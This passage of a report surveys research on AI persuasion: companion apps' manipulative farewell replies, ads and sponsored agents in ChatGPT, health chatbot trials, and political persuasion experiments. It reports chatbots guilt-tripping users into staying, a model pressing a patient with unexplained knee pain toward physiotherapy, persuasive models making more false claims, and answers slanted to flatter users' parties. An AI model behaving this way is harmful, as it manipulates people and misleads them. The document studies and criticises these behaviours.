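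Many users never see such a reply because they leave without saying goodbye. Users said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations with Flourish, Cleverbot (an older chatbot) and a research companion built on GPT-4. If users of the other five apps say goodbye about as often, about 4 to 9 per cent of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. Goodbyes are much more common in long conversations, so the most devoted users are probably the most exposed to these replies.

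In the first experiment on whether these messages work, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. The companion either wished them a peaceful day or used one of five manipulative replies. After the peaceful reply, people stayed for 16 more seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. The most effective manipulative reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," kept them for 98 seconds and drew 3.6 messages. "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" kept them for 42 seconds.

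Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while the other messages tended to make people angry enough to answer back. People did not stay out of enjoyment or guilt. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, including one person who offered to come back after eight o'clock when the companion grabbed them by the arm.

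The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation itself, because almost any question invites an answer, whereas a wish for a peaceful day ends the conversation. A harmless question, such as whether the user would like a reminder tomorrow, would have been a fairer baseline. A later experiment by De Freitas and colleagues also found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others, so a firm that measured only the extra minutes of use could be driving customers away.

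An extra minute spent on an app is hard to fit into the American unfairness test, because the FTC has long held that emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. European law offers more grounds for a challenge. The European Commission's guidance treats continuing to use a service as a decision that the directive protects, and the directive bans undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer. A regulator would have to argue that an app has such power over a user who has grown attached to it. That seems plausible for a lonely user after six months, but much less plausible for a new user after 15 minutes.

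### How ChatGPT carries advertising

Microsoft began running ads in Bing Chat, now called Copilot, in 2023, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose which ads to show them on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI has the largest new business of this kind. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company began showing ads on 9 February 2026 to US adults on the Free plan or Go, the cheaper paid plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that in September they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

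OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads, so someone looking for recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes auctions for the ad space and a language model that infers what the user wants over several turns. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* reports that advertisers can also target lists of people by email address or phone number. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, and OpenAI promises never to show them the chats.

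OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the company's central promise about ads on ChatGPT when he wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you" (quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*). OpenAI also says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic has argued against funding its chatbot through advertising at all.

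If OpenAI keeps its promise, its advertisements will most resemble the Princeton experiments' neutral placement of sponsored books, which barely changed what people chose. Critics doubt that the promised separation is clear enough or will last. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* argues that a grey background and the word "Sponsored" hardly set an advertisement apart, and notes that Google's advertisements gradually lost their coloured background. Reece (2026) thinks a company that earns money from advertisements will struggle not to optimise for more of them.

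OpenAI reported in March that the test had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed the advertisements. It gave no figures, and people might leave an advertisement alone because they haven't noticed it. An outside evaluator could ask the same product questions many times from free and paid accounts and count how often the replies recommend advertisers. A difference would be strong evidence that the promise had failed. Equal results would be less conclusive, because both accounts might use a model whose training already favoured advertisers.

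The promise doesn't cover every chatbot a user may talk to. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that speak for a business after a user clicks its advertisement. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that OpenAI labels these agents and keeps them separate from the user's original chat. The business supplies the instructions and product information, and OpenAI builds the agent.

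In November, OpenAI added a free version. Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* quotes OpenAI's head of monetisation as saying that "the agent that sits behind it should be the same". The word "sponsored" tells users whether the business paid to be there. But users need to know whom the agent represents, and the free agent speaks for the business too. For these agents, the labelled chatbot in the Princeton study is the better comparison, although it presented itself as a guide to the whole catalogue, whereas a business agent represents a single seller.

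The stakes are also rising. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) reports that financial services' share of American spending on ChatGPT advertisements grew from 2 to 13 per cent between April and September. Choosing a bad loan costs a consumer far more than buying a bad book, and Google DeepMind's study found that its chatbot's advantage over static text was largest in finance.

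### Better matches or trust for sale

OpenAI argues that advertising helps people discover products that fit their needs, "including options they might not have found otherwise", and pays for free access. An advertiser can learn much more from a conversation than from a search for "vacuum cleaner". In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), marketing professor Jake Teeny gives the example of a science-fiction fan who receives advertisements for fantasy films but can't stand dragons and elves. A system with this information could stop wasting the fan's time on them. Small firms with good products might also reach buyers who would otherwise choose a famous brand.

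Teeny also warns that an assistant might show a few options out of hundreds, present the sponsored one most convincingly, and leave the buyer with an illusion of choice. People follow an assistant's advice because its unsponsored advice has helped them before. A company that sells influence over the assistant's answers makes money from that trust without giving users a say in the arrangement.

In the Princeton study, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it within a month. That counts against the idea that a pleasant conversation leads to a better match. However, the study could not test paid persuasion fairly, because sponsorship was random and so unrelated to what a reader would like. A fair test would let real advertisers bid, assign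 shoppers at random to the winning product or to the assistant's own first choice, and compare prices, returns and use several months later.

Even if the winning products did well in such a trial, that would not by itself justify letting advertisers pay for a place in the answer. An assistant that already knows about the dragons can recommend the right film without a payment from the studio. The need to fund a free service is a better argument, but it supports advertisements beside the answer, where the user can ignore them.

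## Judging persuasion about health

People expect a health service to act in their interest, so they are probably less guarded with its chatbot than with a shop's. An evaluator should therefore be stricter about what the health chatbot claims and how much it pressures people.

Imagine that Ruth, a bus driver, takes a tablet for high blood pressure because her mother died of a stroke. The tablet makes her need the toilet often, which is difficult on a long route, and after a month she stops taking it. Her pharmacy's records show that she hasn't collected the next packet, so its chatbot sends her a message.

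The goal of the persuasion should be Ruth's own or clearly in her interest. She wants to avoid a stroke, but she has no stake in the pharmacy's target for repeat prescriptions.

The chatbot's claims should match the medical evidence. It can truthfully write that treating high blood pressure lowers the risk of a stroke, but not that Ruth will end up like her mother if she doesn't take the tablets. In *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines*, Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 12 common questions about quitting smoking and scored the answers against an index based on official guidance. An evaluator could test general advice about blood pressure in the same way, but the test wouldn't show whether the advice suits a particular patient.

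The chatbot should also respect a refusal. If Ruth writes that she is finished with tablets, it can tell her how to reach a pharmacist and then drop the subject.

Success should be measured by changes in conduct or health, not by promises, because Ruth might promise to restart her medicine just to end the conversation. Pharmacy records are better evidence, but she might collect the medicine and not take it. A blood pressure reading is better still. Even so, a change in conduct may not be an improvement. For example, the hospital chatbot that cut prescriptions helped patients only if they didn't need the medicines.

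### Consent and pressure

Patients give informed consent when they are capable of deciding, understand the treatment and its alternatives, and agree freely. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would. Frequent trips to the toilet matter to Ruth because of her job, though they might not matter much to an office worker, so a chatbot needs to ask about her job before it can tell her what she needs to know.

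A doctor who only listed the options would leave Ruth without the judgement she came for. If the doctor says "I think you should take it, and here is why", Ruth gets an expert's reasons and can question them. If the doctor pressures her instead, she may give in to avoid disapproval, because she depends on the doctor. Her agreement would then not show that she thinks the treatment is worthwhile, and she may stop mentioning side effects. A chatbot's disapproval probably matters less to her, but a chatbot can easily repeat the pressure every day, and it may miss distress that a doctor would see in her face.

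People can also consent to the persuasion itself. A man who signs up for daily messages pressing him to quit smoking has agreed to something that would be objectionable if his insurer had started it without his consent. The evaluator should check that he knew when he signed up what the messages would be about and how often they would come, and that he can easily stop them.

### The paternalism objection

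Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. Critics can object that a health service that builds a chatbot to change people's behaviour has already decided what is good for them. *Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare* (Chalaguine, Hadoux and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a persuader who wants someone to eat more fruit and less chocolate, while that person wants to indulge in comfort food. Evidence about fruit cannot determine how much the pleasure of eating chocolate is worth.

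One reply is that the persuader and the patient often share a goal. Chalaguine and colleagues also mention a woman who wants to stay healthy so she can see her grandchildren grow up. A chatbot that connects a daily walk with that hope helps her act on her own priorities. Similarly, Ruth's need for the toilet keeps her from something she wants, so suggesting that she ask her doctor about a different drug is not paternalistic.

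This reply is much weaker when people don't have the goal. *Instant messaging-delivered brief motivational interviewing for noncommunicable disease patients* describes a trial of counselling by text message for patients who had no intention of giving up smoking. Assuming that these patients must want to be healthy doesn't solve the problem, because a designer could use such a vague goal to justify almost any instruction. The evaluator should ask users what they want before the conversation and compare their answers with the chatbot's instructions. If the two differ, the chatbot can still offer facts and a recommendation, as a doctor would, but guilt and repetition are even harder to justify. Vaccination can also protect other people, and a chatbot that recommends it for this separate reason should say so.

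### Trials of vaccination

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in March and April 2025 with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Their children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, or the parents weren't sure whether they had. One group received no message, and another read official health material for at least three minutes. Two more groups talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

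Compared with no message, the official material immediately raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 0.53 standard deviations. The chatbot raised it by 0.48 in its usual style and by 0.33 in a more conversational style with short replies. After 45 days, only the official material still had an effect (0.17 standard deviations). None of the three increased the number of parents who reported a vaccination, and American parents were no more likely to click on a link to book one.

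The chatbot would have looked like a success if the trial had compared it only with the no-message group and stopped on the first day. The lack of an effect on vaccinations is not conclusive, because 45 days is a short time to arrange one and the trial recruited fewer people than planned.

More parents also dropped out of the two chatbot groups, where 39 and 33 began the session but never answered the main question, compared with 9 in the reading group. Sehgal and colleagues kept everyone in the analysis by estimating the missing answers from what they knew about each parent. Those who dropped out were slightly more hesitant about vaccines at the start, so the estimates could still overstate how well the chatbots worked.

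Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, found almost the reverse in China. They randomly assigned 180 school classes and analysed 2,671 parents of girls, mostly aged 12 to 15. Parents in half of the classes could use a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks. It drew on a database that public health experts had checked, which included information on where and how to book. The other parents received the usual local promotion. By the end, 7.1 per cent of the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughters or made an appointment, compared with 1.8 per cent of the others. But the chatbot had no detectable effect on parents' willingness to vaccinate, so a survey of intentions would not have detected the change. Over 70 per cent of parents were already willing at the start, and the chatbot may have helped some of them to act.

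Most of that difference comes from appointments that parents reported themselves (75 in the chatbot group and 24 in the other). Official records confirmed only 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the other, partly because the most popular vaccine had a waiting list of at least six months. The percentages also leave out 633 parents whom the researchers couldn't follow up or whose answers were invalid. If none of them booked, the rates fall to 5.7 and 1.5 per cent, which is still a clear difference. The reminders are a more serious problem. Only the chatbot group received one, with a link, every four days, and this may explain part of the effect.

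Hou and colleagues had no direct contact with the girls and acknowledge that this may have affected the girls' autonomy. When a chatbot persuades a parent to have a 14-year-old girl vaccinated, the trial should also record whether the girl agreed.

The best-measured result comes from a simpler system. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, recruited 374 people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong, where the vaccine is free at that age. Half of them could use a chatbot that offered four monthly sessions and chose its content according to how ready they were to get vaccinated. It showed the undecided a video about the disease. It gave those who planned to get vaccinated soon a list of nearby hospitals and asked them when and where they would go. A chatbot sent the other half standard videos with the same information as the government's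 publicity.

A year after the sessions ended, 29.4 per cent of the first group and 18.7 per cent of the second had been vaccinated, and everyone vaccinated had sent in a receipt. The 95 per cent interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.08 to 2.28, so the true benefit could be small. The chatbot answered questions by matching keywords to a prepared database, not with a large language model, so its success is evidence for tailored messages and practical help but little evidence of how well a fluent AI can argue.

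### Smoking, exercise and treatment

Smoking is a good subject for trials because researchers can test breath and saliva for signs of it. In the trial with smokers who had no intention of quitting, participants were tested after 12 months. To count as having quit, they had to exhale less than 4 parts per million of carbon monoxide and have very little cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in their saliva.

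Testing whether people have stopped smoking, rather than relying on what they report, makes a large difference. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation in Low-Income Adults*, a randomised trial of an app with tailored messages, 129 people said after 26 weeks that they hadn't smoked for seven days, but tests confirmed only 60. Some of the others may have skipped the test. Counting only confirmed cases, 16.4 per cent of those with the app had quit, compared with 10.0 per cent of those with QuitGuide, another smoking app. The differences were not statistically significant for 30 days without smoking or for continuous abstinence.

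Research on language models as smoking counsellors is at an earlier stage. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*, tested a chatbot on 106 people. It used motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor draws out people's own reasons for change. In an automated assessment, 98 per cent of its statements followed the method, a higher share than for human counsellors, but participants found it less empathetic than people typically find human counsellors. The researchers measured smokers' confidence that they could quit, before the conversation and a week later, but this doesn't show whether anyone quit. Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, studied 23 smokers and tested only whether a chatbot was practical and acceptable.

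For conversational systems more broadly, *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* cites a meta-analysis of five randomised trials with 58,796 people. Users were 29 per cent more likely than the control groups to have quit after six months. *Artificial Intelligence in Health Promotion and Disease Reduction* lists a single trial of the Smoke-Free app with 57,214 smokers. That trial probably supplied nearly everyone in the meta-analysis, so the large sample is not evidence about a wide range of chatbots.

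The 2026 review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* includes 16 studies of conversational or adaptive systems, on topics such as physical activity and the regular use of breathing machines for sleep apnoea. Fifteen favoured the AI system. This count doesn't show how large the benefits were, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

The review also describes a trial in which Piette and colleagues randomly assigned patients with pain to standard telephone therapy or to an AI-supported version that adjusted the type and amount of contact to their feedback. The AI-supported version was "noninferior", meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. It used much less of the therapists' time, and more of its patients had a meaningful reduction in disability after six months. Therapists remained involved, so the trial doesn't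 justify leaving patients alone with a chatbot.

### When persuasion must stop

A health chatbot also has to recognise when to stop trying to persuade. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-3.5 play a robot that accompanies an older patient to physiotherapy. The patient's lines were always the same: he was not in the mood, he was still not up for it, his knee hurt, and he felt as if he had the flu. The researchers analysed 14 dialogues (13 according to the abstract), each with different background information in the model's instructions.

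In every dialogue, the model stopped urging the patient to attend his physiotherapy session once he mentioned the flu. For his painful knee, however, it suggested in most dialogues that an adjusted session might ease the pain, and in three it strongly recommended one. Physiotherapy does help some painful knees, but the model had no information about this one, which might have been fractured or infected. In one dialogue, it also warned the patient that skipping the session could set back his progress, although its instructions contained nothing about progress.

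The response to flu offers limited reassurance. Flu always came last, after three other objections, so the model may have given up because the objections had accumulated. Each set of instructions was also tested in only one dialogue. Even if the 14 dialogues were independent tests, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. Vonschallen and colleagues later generated five of the dialogues 100 times with each of three models, including the newer GPT-4.1, and found broadly similar wording. But similar wording doesn't show that the models stopped at the same point, since "you should go today" and "you should not go today" are also worded similarly.

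Persuasiveness may conflict with caution here. An assertive and expressive manner made the robot seem more convincing to the 27 people who rated five of the dialogues. According to the published list of instructions, two of the three dialogues that strongly recommended an adjusted session came from prompts that specified that manner.

In earlier research, physiotherapists and caregivers recommended that such a system make three attempts before giving up, and never persuade a patient when this could cause physical harm. Vonschallen and colleagues therefore worry that the model offered alternatives too early in four dialogues, after the patient's second objection. That is debatable, because "No, I am still not up for physiotherapy" could well be a refusal. Three attempts make more sense as a maximum than as a target. A stopping rule for the robot could read:

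1. If the patient mentions pain, fever, dizziness or another new symptom, stop recommending the session and alert a clinician. Do not claim that treatment will help the symptom unless a clinician has confirmed this for the patient. If it could be an emergency, call for help.
2. If the patient clearly refuses, accept the answer, explain how to rebook, and stop.
3. If the patient is only reluctant, ask why and respond to the reason, with no more than three attempts in all.
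4. After stopping, do not return to the subject before the next planned session unless the patient raises it.

To test the rule, the evaluator should vary the order of the patient's lines, so that flu sometimes comes first and knee pain sometimes comes without any refusal. Some versions should use vague wording, such as "my leg feels odd". The evaluator then counts how often the system keeps urging after it should have stopped. If it never does so in 300 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. The evaluator should also count unnecessary stops, since a robot that stops too early is little help to patients who would have welcomed some encouragement.

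### Harms a trial should record

Researchers can easily miss harms they don't look for. *Behavior Change Techniques Associated With Abstinence in a Chat-Based Smoking Cessation Intervention*, for example, states that its researchers did not specifically assess harms or unintended effects. A trial of a health chatbot should plan to record at least five types of harm.

| Harm | Invented example | How to monitor it |
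|---|---|---|
| Wrong treatment | A chatbot urges a man to exercise on a torn ligament | Independent clinicians read every transcript that mentions a symptom or medicine, plus a random sample of the rest; the trial checks medical records for injuries and drug reactions |
| Excess | A dieter reaches a healthy weight and keeps cutting meals | Set a lower limit for weight as well as a target; repeat a questionnaire on eating disorders; look at individual results, because an average can hide one person's dangerous loss |
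| Delay in seeking care | A woman tries the chatbot's breathing exercises for a week before telling anyone about her chest pain | Record when symptoms began and when the person first contacted a clinician; compare delays and emergency admissions between groups |
| Dependence | A man with diabetes no longer dares to choose a meal without asking | Track use after he has learned the routine; switch the chatbot off for a week, with human help available, and see how he manages |
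| Pressure on people in distress | A user writes that she can't cope and receives another reminder about missed tablets | Measure distress before and during the trial; have a person review alarming messages the same day; ask users whether they felt able to say no |

The trial has to look for these harms in the comparison group too, because people who read a leaflet also put off seeing a doctor. It should contact people who drop out, since some may have left because the chatbot upset them.

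Small trials are likely to miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 200, a trial with 106 users, as in the study by Ali and colleagues, would have a 59 per cent chance of seeing no cases. It would take about 600 users to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and many more to show that the chatbot was to blame, so the operator needs to keep monitoring after the launch. Before the trial starts, the researchers should also decide which events will pause it, and give the decision to pause to people who have no stake in the product. One transcript in which the chatbot talks someone out of calling an ambulance should be enough to pause the trial.

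## Judging political persuasion

An evaluator can use blood pressure readings to check whether a health chatbot helped a patient, but no comparable measure shows whether a voter moved in the right direction. Two people voting on a congestion charge can agree on its cost and its effects on traffic and air quality, yet vote in opposite ways because one worries most about children's lungs and the other about drivers who can't afford to pay. Scoring a chatbot by how many people it brought to the "correct" side would therefore only measure agreement with the evaluator.

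The criteria therefore concern how a chatbot persuades and who controls it. Its claims about the charge should be accurate, and it should hold both sides to the same standard. Voters should know that they are talking to an AI and who pays for it, and what they tell it should not reach a campaign without their agreement. The evaluator also has to ask how much influence over the vote one company or campaign gains, which no single transcript can show.

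### Persuading voters with true arguments

A chatbot could change voters' views substantially while telling them only the truth. There is a strong case that this does no harm, since voters who change their minds because of true and relevant facts are doing what voters in a democracy should do. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also treats such persuasion as quite different from manipulation.

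Experiments suggest that facts account for much of the persuasive effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories. When researchers removed the instruction to persuade but let the chatbot present facts and counterarguments, belief in the theories still fell by 11.6 points on average, about as much as with the original instructions. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the effect was about 7 points smaller.

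Selectively chosen facts can mislead even when they are all true. A chatbot could tell voters that a congestion charge would clean the air without mentioning what it would cost night-shift workers, and every sentence would pass a fact-check. To test for this, an evaluator could have some people talk to the one-sided chatbot and others to one that gives the best true arguments for both sides. If the two groups end up with very different opinions, the omissions caused much of the persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the further concern that a rapid stream of claims, even accurate ones, could leave people unable to tell which matter most.

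A different objection is about power. Suppose a company used only true statements to move 1% of its ten million users towards the policy it prefers. It would have influenced 100,000 people who did not elect it and cannot vote it out. Equally strong campaigns for and against the policy would largely cancel out. A large effect from true and balanced arguments is therefore not a harm in itself, but a larger effect increases the damage that an omission, an error or one-sided control can do.

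### American, Canadian and Polish voters

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. In its American experiment, as described in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2,306 citizens talked with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. They knew it was an AI, and the median conversation lasted about six minutes. When the conversation focused on policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. The larger shift was about four times the effect of a typical political advertisement, according to AEI, an American think tank.

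The effects were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Before the 2025 elections in those two countries, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). One plausible reason is that most Americans had already heard a lot about both candidates.

People can move along such a scale without changing their vote. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 5 to 9, for example, will still vote for Trump. The researchers therefore also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. About one in 25 Americans changed their answer, as did roughly one in ten Canadians and Poles. David Rand, a senior author, pointed out that people may not vote the way they say they will. About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

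The chatbots' most common tactic was to be polite and offer evidence, and they were far less persuasive when told not to use facts.

### What makes a model persuasive

In a companion study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested which changes to a chatbot make it more persuasive. They had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

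| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message by the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, open-source models | 2.3 |
| The same, models as their developers release them | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
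| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would change the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the large AI companies therefore can't stop a determined group from building its own persuasive chatbot.

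Telling the model to supply facts made it more persuasive than any of seven other sets of instructions did. Two of those seven, moral reframing (tying an argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (long, sympathetic listening), worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

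The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian report on a Bloomberg column, says GPT-4o's accuracy fell 16 points, from 78 to 62 per cent, when it was told to concentrate on facts. It made more than 25 claims per conversation under those instructions and fewer than ten under the others. At those rates, a voter would hear about eight true claims and two false ones in a conversation with ten claims, but 15 or 16 true ones and nine or ten false ones in a conversation with 25.

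Because of this trade-off, an evaluator should count the false claims in each conversation as well as the percentage of claims that are false, and should repeat the check whenever the operator changes the instructions. The trade-off doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones, because a model that has to keep producing factual claims may run out of well-supported ones.

### Against debaters and canvassers

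*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes a much harder contest than earlier comparisons with online workers. Between October 2025 and May 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants exchanged typed messages about a British policy with a human or an AI, without learning which. The human debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, and the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

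| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points of persuasion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
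| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters question the AI, see how much each of their own conversations had changed people's views, and read what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Among people who had opposed a policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

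The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned dropped by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how well it understood them.

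That experiment changed the speed, the length and the number of claims together, so it can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments, telling the chatbot to be brief halved its words and cut its claims by about a third without detectably reducing its persuasiveness. Extra claims may add little persuasive effect beyond some number.

The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied, so evaluators can't rely on users to report inaccurate political claims. False claims were also associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

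In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what each donation would achieve, which the researchers said had worked well in an earlier study of political action.

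Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers again asked 2,782 people from the policy experiments for their opinions, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. People in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

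The canvassers also had to type to strangers, who could not see or hear them. The result therefore applies to text chats and is weak evidence about conversations on a doorstep or with a friend.

### Equal treatment of the parties

The simplest test of equal treatment is to ask the chatbot to make the case for one candidate, repeat the request with the other candidate's name, and compare its willingness, the length of its answers, its caveats and the accuracy of its claims. The answers can differ even when the chatbot applies the same standards to both candidates. For example, if one candidate has made many more false statements, an accurate summary will contain more corrections for that candidate.

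The models in the December 2025 studies failed on accuracy. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, highlight that chatbots made less accurate claims when they supported right-wing positions. Rand's explanation is that the models reproduce patterns in their training data and that right-leaning material on the internet tends to be less accurate. Whatever the cause, voters who hear the right-wing case from such a chatbot get less accurate information. The gap between 4 and 2.3 points in the American experiment is weaker evidence of unequal treatment, because the two chatbots argued for different candidates to different people.

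Tests run from a blank account can miss political slant that depends on the user. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes an audit in the last days before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In five states with close Senate races, 160 people sent the same questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory of past conversations switched on and off. Two AI judges rated the partisan slant of each answer. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, mostly through what they emphasised. A history summary written for pupils can also slant through what it emphasises.

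This shift is small, and it would disappear from an average over all users because answers to Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. Each voter would still get answers that slightly flatter their own side.

ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice, but it recommended candidates much more often when people could talk freely. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, a newspaper report in Arabic, describes a Yale study of about 2,500 weekly chatbot users in October, of whom 36 per cent asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended someone in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent. The Yale researchers didn't measure whether these recommendations were accurate or biased, but their results show that an audit using single questions can miss most of the advice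 a chatbot gives.

A chatbot's answers can also change after an election. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) repeats the audit about a week after the vote, with 167 people and the questions in the past tense. ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. The share of its answers about voting that cited an official source of voting information fell from 78 per cent before the election to zero afterwards. These results are preliminary, and the lean towards Democrats could partly reflect the priorities in the questions, such as the cost of childcare. An evaluator should test a chatbot year-round, with equal numbers of each party's campaign priorities.

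### Telling voters who is speaking and who pays

Labelling political messages as AI-written doesn't seem to make them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a study of 1,601 Americans by Gallegos and colleagues, some participants were told that an AI had written a policy message, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The labels made little difference to how far the message changed their views. PsyPost reports a similar result from Chen and colleagues' experiments with conversations about immigration, in which a chatbot that posed as a human was about as persuasive as one that identified itself as an AI.

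Recognising a chatbot's bias may not help much either. In another experiment with politically biased chatbots, also described by PsyPost, about half of the people who talked to one recognised the bias, but they were swayed as much as those who didn't. There is some evidence that stronger notices help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports tests of a general warning before the conversation, and of the same warning with an explanation of what the chatbot was trying to do.

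The test of a label, as with a sales chatbot, is whether people can say afterwards who was speaking and who paid. A label can pass this test without reducing persuasion, since a good argument remains good whoever wrote it. Voters may want to know the source for other reasons, such as deciding what to reveal about themselves.

A campaign chatbot can disclose its sponsor without making clear that it is an AI. CBS News tested a demonstration bot from Convos.ai, a company that sells AI texting to campaigns. The bot opened with "I'm an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which many people would read as coming from a human. It described itself as a digital assistant only when the reporter asked whether it was a campaign worker. Most American states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with an AI.

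### What voters reveal

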